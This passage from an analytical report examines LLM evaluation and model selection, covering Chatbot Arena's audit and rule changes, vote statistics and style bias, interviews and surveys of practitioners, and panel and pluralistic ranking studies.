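|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain the audit reported. Arena correctly objected that this was not a gain on Chatbot Arena, because GPT-4o had judged the comparisons on a fixed set of prompts. GPT-4o's judgments may favor features that human voters do not. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can tune a small model for the kind of prompt Arena receives.

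Singh and colleagues also concluded that the improvement was specific to Arena, because scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. MMLU is a poor check of this, because a model could become much better at writing letters or explaining code without learning more facts. A test on open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Arena ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released to the public. Readers might have guessed this from the entry's name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but could not tell from it how the two versions differed.

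In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it would update its rules.

More votes would not have fixed this problem, because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that voters rated was customised and differed from the one people could download. Extra votes would only have measured the customised version more precisely, and a developer could still have chosen Maverick because of a score that accurately described a different model. If Meta had only released a variant that scored well by luck, more votes would have moved its score back towards the true value.

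According to Arena (2026), developers must now keep a ranked model available through its programming interface for at least 30 days after launch. They may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A company that uses the same model in its own product will normally write its own system prompt, so the answers may differ in length and tone from those the voters saw.

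### What Arena changed after the audit

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted one and parts of others.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules or response |
|---|---|
| Publish every test result, including those of withdrawn variants | Private results still go only to the developer, but nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun |
| Set a limit on private variants, for example three at once | No fixed number; all developers may test several if Arena has room |
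| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena promised clearer information about retired models, but no quotas |
| Give more battles to pairs with uncertain results | Leading and new models can still appear more often |
| Publish a full list of removed models | Arena has kept a public list since 15 June 2025 |

Arena also added a warning label. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader current rule, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before its release is preliminary until Arena has "enough" new votes.

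The label is most useful if the final score relies mainly on votes cast after release. If Arena pools old and new votes, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point gain from luck in 3,000 earlier votes only to about seven points. Excluding the earlier votes would remove that gain entirely.

Readers cannot learn from any label how many variants a developer tried. Publishing that number would help them judge how much selection might have raised the winning score, without revealing anyone's unreleased technology.

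### How few votes can change a rank

When scores are close, a small number of votes can also change the ranks. For a model with n battles against opponents of similar strength, changing one loss into a win adds about 695/n points to its Bradley-Terry score. The table shows how many votes would have to change to close a given gap.

| Gap between two models | With 1,000 battles | With 10,000 battles |
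|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 votes | 29 votes |
| 7 points | 10 votes | 101 votes |
| 26 points | 37 votes | 374 votes |

In early September 2026, the top two models were two points apart. If the lower one had 10,000 battles, 0.3% of its votes could have closed the gap. In November the gap was seven points, and about 1% of the votes could have closed it. When a model enters the leaderboard with the minimum of 1,000 votes, ten people could move it by seven points.

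Arena's margins of error account for chance but not for dishonest votes. If a group of people always voted for one company's models, those models' scores would rise and the margins of error would stay about the same.

Singh and colleagues cite studies showing that people can manipulate Arena's ranking, in some cases cheaply, but did not investigate dishonest voting themselves. Arena makes manipulation harder with bot detection, limits on repeated voting and checks for suspicious patterns, but outsiders cannot tell how much still occurs.

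### Length and formatting

Honest voters also often prefer answers that are longer or that use headings, lists and bold type, and a developer can add length and formatting without improving the content. Arena estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes by adding terms for them to the Bradley-Terry fit, much as it does for an answer's position on the screen.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A writes the longer answer in 90% of their battles. A then wins 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and an ordinary rating fit puts A 56 points ahead of B.

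With a term for length, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a − s × d) / 400))

where d is 1 if A's answer is longer and −1 if B's is, and s is the advantage of the longer answer in points. A wins 60% of the battles in which it writes more and 40% of those in which it writes less. The best fit is therefore a length advantage of 70 points and no difference between the models. A practical version would use the actual difference in length and add similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

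The adjustment removes the effect of length regardless of why voters preferred the longer answer. This makes the ranking fairer if A's extra paragraph was padding, but penalises A for being helpful if the paragraph explained an exception in an insurance policy. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone, and would have to compare answers with the same content in different styles or ask experts whether the additional material was useful.

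A single length term also describes only the average voter and prompt. A customer with a simple question may want one sentence, while a lawyer may want every condition. The adjustment covers only what Arena measures, such as the number of words and headings, so a developer could still win votes with flattery or a confident tone.

The adjusted ranking therefore measures something different from the unadjusted one, rather than simply measuring the same thing more accurately. It estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, whereas the unadjusted ranking estimates which they prefer as the models actually write. A builder-consumer that controls length and layout through its own instructions will probably find the adjusted ranking more useful. Someone who uses a chatbot without changing its style may have more reason to look at the unadjusted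 one.

### Arena as a business

LMArena did not yet sell evaluations at the time of the audit. In May 2025 it announced $100 million in initial funding, and in a post about the funding it promised to remain "neutral, open, community-driven". It introduced its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025.

In January 2026 the company raised $150 million, and Reuters reported that its valuation had tripled to $1.7 billion in about eight months. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By then its annualized revenue had more than tripled from $30 million in January. In addition to collecting preference judgements, Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks as agents.

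Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Sacra, an investment research firm, says the revenue depends on how many evaluations, votes and prompts customers use. If developers pay to compare unreleased variants, the limit Singh and colleagues proposed would reduce Arena's income. Arena has a financial reason to allow extensive private testing, even if it treats every customer equally.

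Arena also has a strong reason to keep the ranking fair. Developers pay for its evaluations partly because other people trust the results, and they would leave if evidence showed that another customer had bought a better rank. Blind voting and published software limit how much staff could manipulate the ranking unnoticed. Arena's rules also prevent anyone from halting a public model's test, so a paying customer cannot withdraw a released model when its score looks poor.

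The public evidence does not show that payment has affected any model's rank. But the audit's data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so the audit could not have detected such an effect. Outsiders can recalculate scores from the votes Arena releases, but Singh and colleagues found that those releases leave out private battles. To check whether paying customers receive better treatment, an independent auditor would need confidential access to the private tests, the customer list and data on how often each model appeared.

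## Interviews and surveys: how builders and researchers choose models

Even a leaderboard that an audit finds fair can lead a builder to the wrong model. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic concept of utility to explain why. Since then, researchers have asked people how they choose models and what they think of published scores.

### Why the top model can be the wrong choice

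In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated both practitioners and the leaderboard as consumers of models to compare their preferences. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank, which usually depends only on accuracy. Practitioners also benefit from a model that is cheap, fast and reliable on inputs unlike those in the test.

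A typical leaderboard therefore ranks models as if they were all free to run. The top-ranked model can be worthless to a practitioner who can't afford to run it. Small improvements can also go unrewarded. If the leading model scores 92% and the next one 81%, raising the second to 85% leaves the ranking unchanged, although its users get better results. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that this gives developers too little reason to build light, moderately accurate models, which some practitioners want.

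Suppose the insurance-letter company is choosing between two models. Model A writes a usable letter 95% of the time and costs five cents a letter. Model B writes a usable letter 94% of the time and costs one cent. A clerk corrects the unusable letters.

| Cost per 1,000 letters | Model A, ranked first | Model B, ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $50 | $10 |
| Total if each correction costs $1 | $100 | $70 |
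| Total if each correction costs $10 | $550 | $610 |

B is the better choice if a correction costs less than $4, and A is better if it costs more. The ranking orders them correctly by accuracy in both cases, but to choose between them the company also has to know how much a bad letter costs.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that no single ranking could suit everyone. They asked leaderboards to publish figures such as model size, energy use and response time so that readers could make their own rankings. Arena's November 2026 snapshot partly meets that request by giving the cost of a typical task.

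The argument proves that a ranking can diverge from a buyer's interests, but not how often or by how much. Although it dates from 2020, when leaderboards mostly ranked models by automatic benchmarks, it still applies to rankings based on preference judgements, because voters on a free website don't pay for the answers.

### Published scores rule models out more than they decide

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The team picked out 521 passages from the transcripts, mostly single sentences, and labelled them by topic. They ended up with 85 labels in 13 categories and settled disagreements by discussion.

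All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. Bad scores usually had more influence than good ones, since a sharp drop could end a project but a high score did not guarantee a release.

A better score was often enough for academics, because reviewers expect a new method to beat the existing ones, but product and policy people needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose. One interviewee gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to rely on the models or wait until they reach 95%, and it would interpret them differently if human lawyers scored 60%.

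The labelled passages suggest that benchmark scores sometimes influence decisions. Ten passages described a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 described a result that influenced a decision, and only two described a result that had no influence. These counts combine passages from all three groups, so one academic who spoke at length could account for several. One software developer, however, said they had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark.

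In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and through other participants. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew or trusted. Three used leaderboards to narrow their choices. All three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best models, but those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not feel this pressure.

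Five of the eight participants Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the researchers recorded sceptical use in only six interviews. These counts don't support their conclusion that all eight distrusted leaderboards yet continued to use them. All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to fixed benchmarks, but the interviewer had just shown them examples of both, so some were giving a first impression. The finding about recommendations is more convincing, because participants were describing how they had actually chosen models.

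### What people think the scores leave out

If the utility argument is right, buyers should complain about missing prices. Seven of the eight Waterloo participants wanted leaderboards to show costs. In the 2024 interviews, however, Hardy and colleagues labelled only one passage as concerning information about what a task costs. Their prepared questions did not mention cost, and researchers on small academic budgets have more reason to bring it up than product teams do.

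The 2024 interviewees complained more about relevance. One who was developing tests of medical models had found that multiple-choice questions did not predict well how models performed in a clinic. Another worked on safety at a company with its own rules about acceptable answers, which no public benchmark could test. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor way to tell which of two people is healthier.

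People also distrust scores because developers have reasons to inflate them. A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking "has become like propaganda". Seven of the eight Waterloo participants knew that developers could tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and one mentioned the Llama 4 episode. One of the 2024 interviewees kept test data private so that developers could not train on it.

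*From Feelings to Metrics* gives the most detailed list of missing qualities. It surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or judging a model informally by trying it on one's own prompts. The volunteers were recruited through social media, including X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. The table shows which qualities mattered most to them in a model's answers and which they thought benchmarks measured badly.

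| Quality | Matters most in answers | Benchmarks measure it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 92% | not an option |
| Clarity | 59% | 27% |
| Fit with the person's own work | 41% | 61% |
| Tone and style | 33% | 41% |
| Consistency | 20% | 32% |
| Handling of vague requests | 18% | 34% |
| Trustworthiness and safety | not an option | 27% |

The questionnaire may have produced some of the overlap between the two columns. Before the first question, participants read a description of vibe-testing that mentioned usefulness for their work, clarity, tone and the handling of ambiguity. They had little chance to report that benchmarks measure correctness badly, because that answer was not on the list.

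The survey also found that 86% of participants had used a model that felt much better or worse than its scores suggested, though a single instance in years of daily use would be enough for a "yes". When participants rated how closely their impressions matched published scores, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), half chose 5 or 6 and only 23% chose 2 or 3. Participants seem to regard benchmark scores as roughly right but incomplete.

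The same researchers collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Reviewers judged some qualities missing from the survey's answer options, such as whether a model resisted instructions, whether it gave the reader too much at once, and whether it felt human or robotic. The researchers chose these comparisons for variety, so they cannot show how common each concern is.

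### Why people still test by hand

Participants in *More than Marketing?* agreed that benchmarks should supplement human evaluation and could not replace it. One reason was that people find failures nobody thought to test for. A participant who developed speech recognition was satisfied with the available benchmarks, but still wanted a speaker of each language to spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

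Human evaluation also stays useful longer than benchmarks do. Models often reach the top of a benchmark's scale, after which their scores no longer distinguish them. One policy researcher doubted that many current benchmarks would still be in use in five years. People can judge a new kind of model without waiting for a new test. Another participant wanted measures of how people and models work together, which existing benchmarks mostly lacked.

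The human evaluation they described was usually a developer trying out their own model. Many said they couldn't afford to pay raters for anything more thorough. A developer is a poor stand-in for an end user because the developer knows how to phrase a request and what the model is supposed to do with it. The high price of preference judgements therefore affects product teams as well as academic studies, because it leads the teams to use their own staff instead of independent raters.

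Vibe-testing is equally informal. Of the people surveyed, 73% tried tasks from their own work and 65% compared answers from different models, but only 39% ran the same prompt more than once. About half made up their prompts as they went along and only 10% had a consistent set, so most of these tests cannot be repeated, even by the person who ran them. If someone tries one model in March and another in June with different prompts, the prompts may explain any difference in the results.

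### How companies choose

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied companies that build AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 described systems already in use or on trial. One of the researchers, Ion Stoica, co-founded Arena, and two work at IBM, which sells its own models.

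The interviewed teams tried the most powerful models they had access to and picked the one that worked best in their product. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models. They considered the running cost negligible beside the cost of the experts whose work the agents supported, such as doctors and senior engineers. Their position resembles the last row of the insurance example, where mistakes are expensive enough to justify the price of the more accurate model. A team that maintained computer infrastructure instead adapted an open model to run on its own hardware, because paying for each request would have cost too much at its volume of work.

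Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, product monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five had built their own test sets. Some teams worked in regulated fields without public data, and another adapted its product so much for each client that no standard test would fit. In the survey, 74% of the 31 respondents to the question relied on people to check their system's work. This figure includes staff who approve an agent's actions in daily use, so it does not measure how many companies run preference evaluations.

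The interviews also suggest why builders may ignore a new model with a better score. Teams write their prompts and tests around one model's behavior, and those prompts and tests can fail with a newer one. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

Smaller companies appear to have less evidence to guide their choice. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies with ties to a start-up accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Several of the researchers work at MiraclePlus, an accelerator. Seven companies had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, nine only looked over a small set of examples by hand, and three had structured test data and automated tests. At 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new model or prompt had improved their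 product, and two reported none.

Large companies have similar problems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft teams, with 332 survey responses, in which only 36% had proper ways to evaluate products built on language models. Some companies do write their own tests. Salesforce, for example, wrote a benchmark for sales and customer-service tasks such as finding prospects and summarising service cases (Fortune, 2025).

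Builders have good reason to test the whole product, because the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Lu and colleagues tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex, a gap that a ranking of models alone would not have predicted.

Testing the whole product makes failures harder to explain, however. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on other companies' models. Some had many evaluation results but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search that supplied documents to the model, or the model. If an insurance letter states the wrong sum, for example, the software may have retrieved the wrong policy, in which case a higher-ranked model would repeat the mistake.

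Usage records help check what builders say about their choices. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, and found that apps commonly used several models at once. Half of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed also combined models, some to send simple work to cheaper ones. Both findings fit the idea that different models suit different jobs, although a marketplace with many models probably attracts customers who want more than one.

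Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested using such records to infer what practitioners value, but warned that people may choose a model without complete information. A popular model may have been the best choice for its users, or just the one their colleagues recommended.

### Whether private tests choose better models

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what people want from an evaluation and why they distrust published scores. They can't show that people who rely on their own tests end up with better models. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* all had an agent in use or on trial. Other teams may have chosen models in the same way and failed, but the sample would not have included them.

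A private test can be relevant but too small to identify the better model reliably. Suppose the insurance company's customers would prefer model A's letters to model B's 60% of the time. The company asks customers to compare ten pairs of letters and chooses the model that wins more often. A would win 63% of such tests, B would win 17%, and the rest would be ties. If the company settles ties by tossing a coin, it picks the right model about 73% of the time. Detecting this difference reliably takes 263 decisive judgements.

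A public leaderboard has the opposite weakness, because it has thousands of votes, but on other people's prompts. It would be the better guide for this company only if it identified the customers' favourite in more than 73% of similar pairs. If employees rather than customers judge the letters, the private test becomes less relevant too, and that threshold falls.

Researchers could compare companies' own tests with a public ranking by asking a group of companies to record which model each method favours. Where the methods disagree, the company could give each model to a random half of its customers and measure the results. Companies where both methods favour the same model would add nothing to the comparison.

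## Panel studies: whose preferences a ranking represents

A panel study is a compromise between a company's small private test and a public ranking based on strangers' votes. The evaluator recruits people from chosen groups and records who they are. The evaluator can then rank the models for each group as well as for the whole panel.

### How the HUMAINE panel worked

Petrova and colleagues at Prolific divided the participants in their panel study, HUMAINE, into 22 groups. Each country had three age groups, four ethnic groups and several political groups (three in the United States, five in Britain). The groups overlap, so a 60-year-old white Labour voter in Britain belongs to three of them.

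Each participant chose a topic and talked with two unnamed models, both of which received every message. Participants could judge the models only after three exchanges, and the median conversation had six. They then said which model handled the task and reasoned better, which communicated better, which kept the conversation flowing, which seemed more trustworthy, ethical and safe, and which won overall. They could call a tie on any of the five questions. The first four questions came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. The researchers merged many of these qualities because participants hardly distinguished them.

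The median participant took 15 minutes, which at £9 an hour is £2.25 in pay. The study's 119,890 answers amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person, so they can show how groups differ but not whether any one person consistently prefers a model.

### Stratified recruitment and reweighting

Stratified recruitment means filling a separate quota for each group. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 40 of its members, too few to compare even two models reliably. A stratified study might recruit 300 of them. HUMAINE has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of its groups.

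These quotas make small groups count for too much in the overall result. Evaluators correct this by reweighting, which gives each group the influence it would have in the population. Suppose a panel compares models A and B:

| Age group | Judgements | Prefer model A | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 100 | 62% | 20% |
| 35 to 54 | 100 | 52% | 30% |
| 55 and over | 100 | 42% | 50% |

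Suppose a panel compares models A and B, with 100 participants in each of three age groups giving one judgement each. A wins 62% of judgements in the youngest group, 52% in the middle group and 42% in the oldest, which is 52% overall. If the groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, A's weighted share is 0.2 × 62 + 0.3 × 52 + 0.5 × 42 = 49%, so B wins. Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, because the result now depends heavily on the 100 oldest participants. The 300 judgements give about as much precision as 263 equally weighted ones.

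Petrova and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model extended to handle ties. It gives each language model an overall strength, plus an adjustment for each group a participant belongs to. The fitting procedure shrinks uncertain adjustments towards zero. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting them by population shares. They describe these shares as census data, although neither country's census records party support.

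Reweighting corrects only for the traits the evaluator recorded. If people over 55 who take paid online studies are more comfortable with computers than others their age, giving their answers more weight will not make those answers typical of the age group.

### How the rankings differed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below it, rankings depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

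Chance explains part of these shifts. With 28 models, each group supplies only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so before any adjustment by the fit, chance would typically move a score by 25 to 30 points, enough to reorder models of similar strength. But the groups are of similar size whether people are divided by age, politics or ethnicity, so chance should move ranks about equally in each case. The much larger shift for age is therefore good evidence of a real difference, while the shifts for politics and ethnicity could be mostly noise.

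The age effect may also depend on the task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of models on marketing work, found no significant differences in model rankings by age or gender. However, its best model would beat its worst only about 57% of the time, so such differences would have been hard to detect.

Participants called a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgements about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little to judge safety by. Someone who asks two models about football learns almost nothing about how either would handle a dangerous request. An evaluator would need about 2,090 judgements to get 731 decisive ones at a 65% tie rate, compared with about 810 at a 10% tie rate.

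Older participants declared ties more often. The tie rate for the overall winner was 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. For task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%.

### What the panel leaves out

HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, but most took part because Prolific paid them, and they did not have to act on the answers. The researchers automatically classified 71.5% of conversations as requests for information and only 2.4% as requests for technical help. The results are a weak guide for a company choosing a model to write code or insurance letters.

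The results also cover only two countries, and an evaluator can't safely predict what older Labour voters want by adding the result for older people to the result for Labour voters. The fit assumes that the effect of age is the same whatever a person's politics or ethnicity. When Petrova and colleagues tested this on tie rates, combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. Some of the larger figures may be noise, since one British combination had only 26 observations.

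Prolific also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that unrepresentative samples mislead. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* lists access to a diverse, representative participant pool among what the company brings to evaluation. The company has released the data, so other researchers can check the rankings.

### Whether individuals agree with the overall ranking

People in the same group may still disagree. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such disagreement in an early public set of Arena votes. Of 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had voted in at least 25 battles and produced a separate ranking of up to 20 models for each. They measured the rank correlation between each person's ranking and the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

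Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 using Elo. They concluded that a single global leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark for repetitive AI writing, later cited both figures as evidence that rankings depend on who votes.

The votes do not support such a strong conclusion. The users entered an average of 59 prompts each, which gives each of 20 models about six battles. With so few battles, chance would typically move a score by about 140 points. If all 115 users had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, the ranking from a user with 59 votes would still correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.57, and the ranking from a user with 25 votes at about 0.41. The Elo result of 0.43 could therefore arise without any disagreement between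 users.

Ordinary noise of this size does not explain the figure of 0.04. Personal taste does not explain it either, because both figures come from the same votes. A user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's own votes, so other people's preferences cannot affect them. This conflicts with the suggestion by Gârbacea and colleagues that Elo smooths each person's ratings towards the overall ranking.

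A likelier explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. If a model wins all its battles, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Over three battles, even an evenly matched model has a one-in-four chance of winning them all or losing them all. In either case, the published score may depend as much on the software's settings as on the votes.

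### Separating noise from disagreement

A split-half check would help to settle the question. The evaluator divides each person's votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and measures the correlation r between the two rankings. If someone's halves barely agree with each other, nobody should expect that person's ranking to agree with anyone else's. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reliability of the full set of votes:

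reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation to expect with a noise-free ranking. Both formulas are approximate for rank correlations.

| Correlation between halves | Reliability of all the votes | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

If the halves correlated at 0.10, the Elo result of 0.43 would not be evidence that people disagree. If they correlated at 0.60, much of the gap between 0.43 and 1 would be real disagreement.

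Other researchers already use this check. *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies it to people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares nine ways of ranking models by persuasiveness. Eight had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences between those eight methods' rankings.

An evaluator could also replace each user's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. If the resulting rankings correlated just as weakly with the overall ranking, the low correlations would not be evidence of differences in individual taste.

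Gârbacea and colleagues report neither check. They calculated a confidence interval for the average correlation and tested whether it differed from zero, which shows how precisely they measured the average but not why it was low. Their better evidence for personal taste is that a user's topics and writing style helped predict that user's model scores, reducing the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average for everyone. If the individual scores were pure noise, the predictions should not have improved. But the researchers tested the predictors on only 18 users and chose the one that did best on those same users, so the reported gains are probably too large.

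People can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. When they had originally called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded such judgements when testing models.

Grouping Arena votes by language has the same problem. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) fitted separate rankings of 52 models to votes in different languages and on different tasks. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last among people writing in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. But the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two battles per model, and tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 52 adjustable scores, a ranking can fit 50 votes almost perfectly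 even if people voted at random. Random groups of votes produced a smaller spread of scores, but that comparison is fair only if those groups were just as small.

Moondra and colleagues also found that 72% of decisive votes cancelled out, because someone else had made the opposite choice between the same two models. This can happen without groups that have conflicting tastes. If the better model in every pair won 64 of 100 votes, 36 votes on each side would cancel, also giving 72%. A stronger test would be to fit each language's ranking to some of its votes and use it to predict the rest.

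### Leaderboards that represent minorities

If a large group does share strong preferences, an average can hide them. Suppose the insurance company's customers fall into three groups:

| Customers who want | Share | Models from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Short letters | 35% | A, B, C, D |
| Formal letters | 25% | B, A, C, D |
| Full explanations | 40% | D, C, B, A |

If every pair of models is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry ranking puts B first, followed by A, C and D. D comes last because 60% of customers prefer each of the other models to it. A company that tried only the top three would therefore miss the largest group's favourite.

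Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, proposed a ranking that would include such a model near the top. They used local stability, a rule from the theory of elections. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A stable ranking must pass this test for its top model, its top two, its top three and so on.

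In the example, the Bradley-Terry ranking fails at length three, because 40% of customers prefer D to A, B and C, which is above the 33% limit. The order B, D, A, C passes at every length, but readers would have to interpret it differently. D ranks second because it serves people whom B does not, even though most customers would still prefer A to D.

An evaluator can't find such groups from pairwise totals alone. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations choosing among six models. In one, 60% of people rank the models in one order and 40% in the reverse order. In the other, tastes are mixed and everyone's favourite is among the same three models. Both populations produce identical results for every pair, and so the same Bradley-Terry ranking. The evaluator needs several judgements from each person to tell the two populations apart.

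The proposed method therefore requires more comparisons from each user as the list grows, and it chooses which pairs to show. It builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the users dissatisfied with earlier choices. It cannot work from Arena's existing votes alone, and users who vote only once contribute little.

The mathematical guarantee is too weak for practical leaderboards. For a full ranking of k models, Haghtalab and colleagues proved a limit of about 64/k instead of 1/k. This limit exceeds 100% for lists shorter than 64 models, so it places no restriction on a top-ten list.

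Their simulation is more encouraging. They treated 20 types of prompt on Arena as 20 groups of users and generated rankings of 20 models around each group's average. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and top five when users within a group agreed closely, but passed when they varied widely. The new methods passed for top lists of every length in both cases. The simulation does not show that real users divide this way, because one person may ask for both code and poems.

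Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, proposed a set of winners instead of a ranking. Their method assigns each model a probability, chosen so that the mixture does as well as possible in the group it serves worst. A standard version, which ignored groups, selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro from Arena votes. When the researchers divided the votes into four language groups, their version selected four models. A company could use the set as a shortlist for its own tests, since it would not normally choose its model by lottery.

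### Beyond the United States and Britain

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an older collection of preferences that covers a broader range of countries. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 models in late 2023. They saw up to four answers to their first message and rated each on a sliding scale. The researchers steered many conversations towards values or controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

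Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These models are long obsolete, and chance may account for part of the shifts. The researchers aimed for at least 300 participants each from the United States and Britain, which left at most about 900 for everywhere else. They found that samples of 100 gave very noisy rankings.

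PRISM gives better evidence that no single model suited everyone. The model that Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of being the favourite when shown with three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone. Compared with letting a representative sample of 100 choose, this tended to raise the average rating across the population but lower it among non-white people.

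PRISM's support for HUMAINE is not fully independent. Both studies recruited participants through Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues thank Andrew Gordon, a Prolific consultant who co-wrote HUMAINE, for advice on PRISM. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Evidence from other languages suggests that overall rankings partly hold across languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests accuracy rather than preference, found that rankings within each language mostly followed the global one, although the top model could differ. The French government runs a voting site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), and has published a leaderboard since November 2025. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from the site and found that voters favoured answers with more bold type and a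 more varied vocabulary. Adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The site adds votes in another language, but its voters choose to take part, as Arena's do, so the problem of who votes remains.

The best recent evidence on national populations comes from a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for it, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests in a local language, with four possible answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to reflect different values. For example, one reply to a bereaved person might mention faith, while another might mention only time and support.

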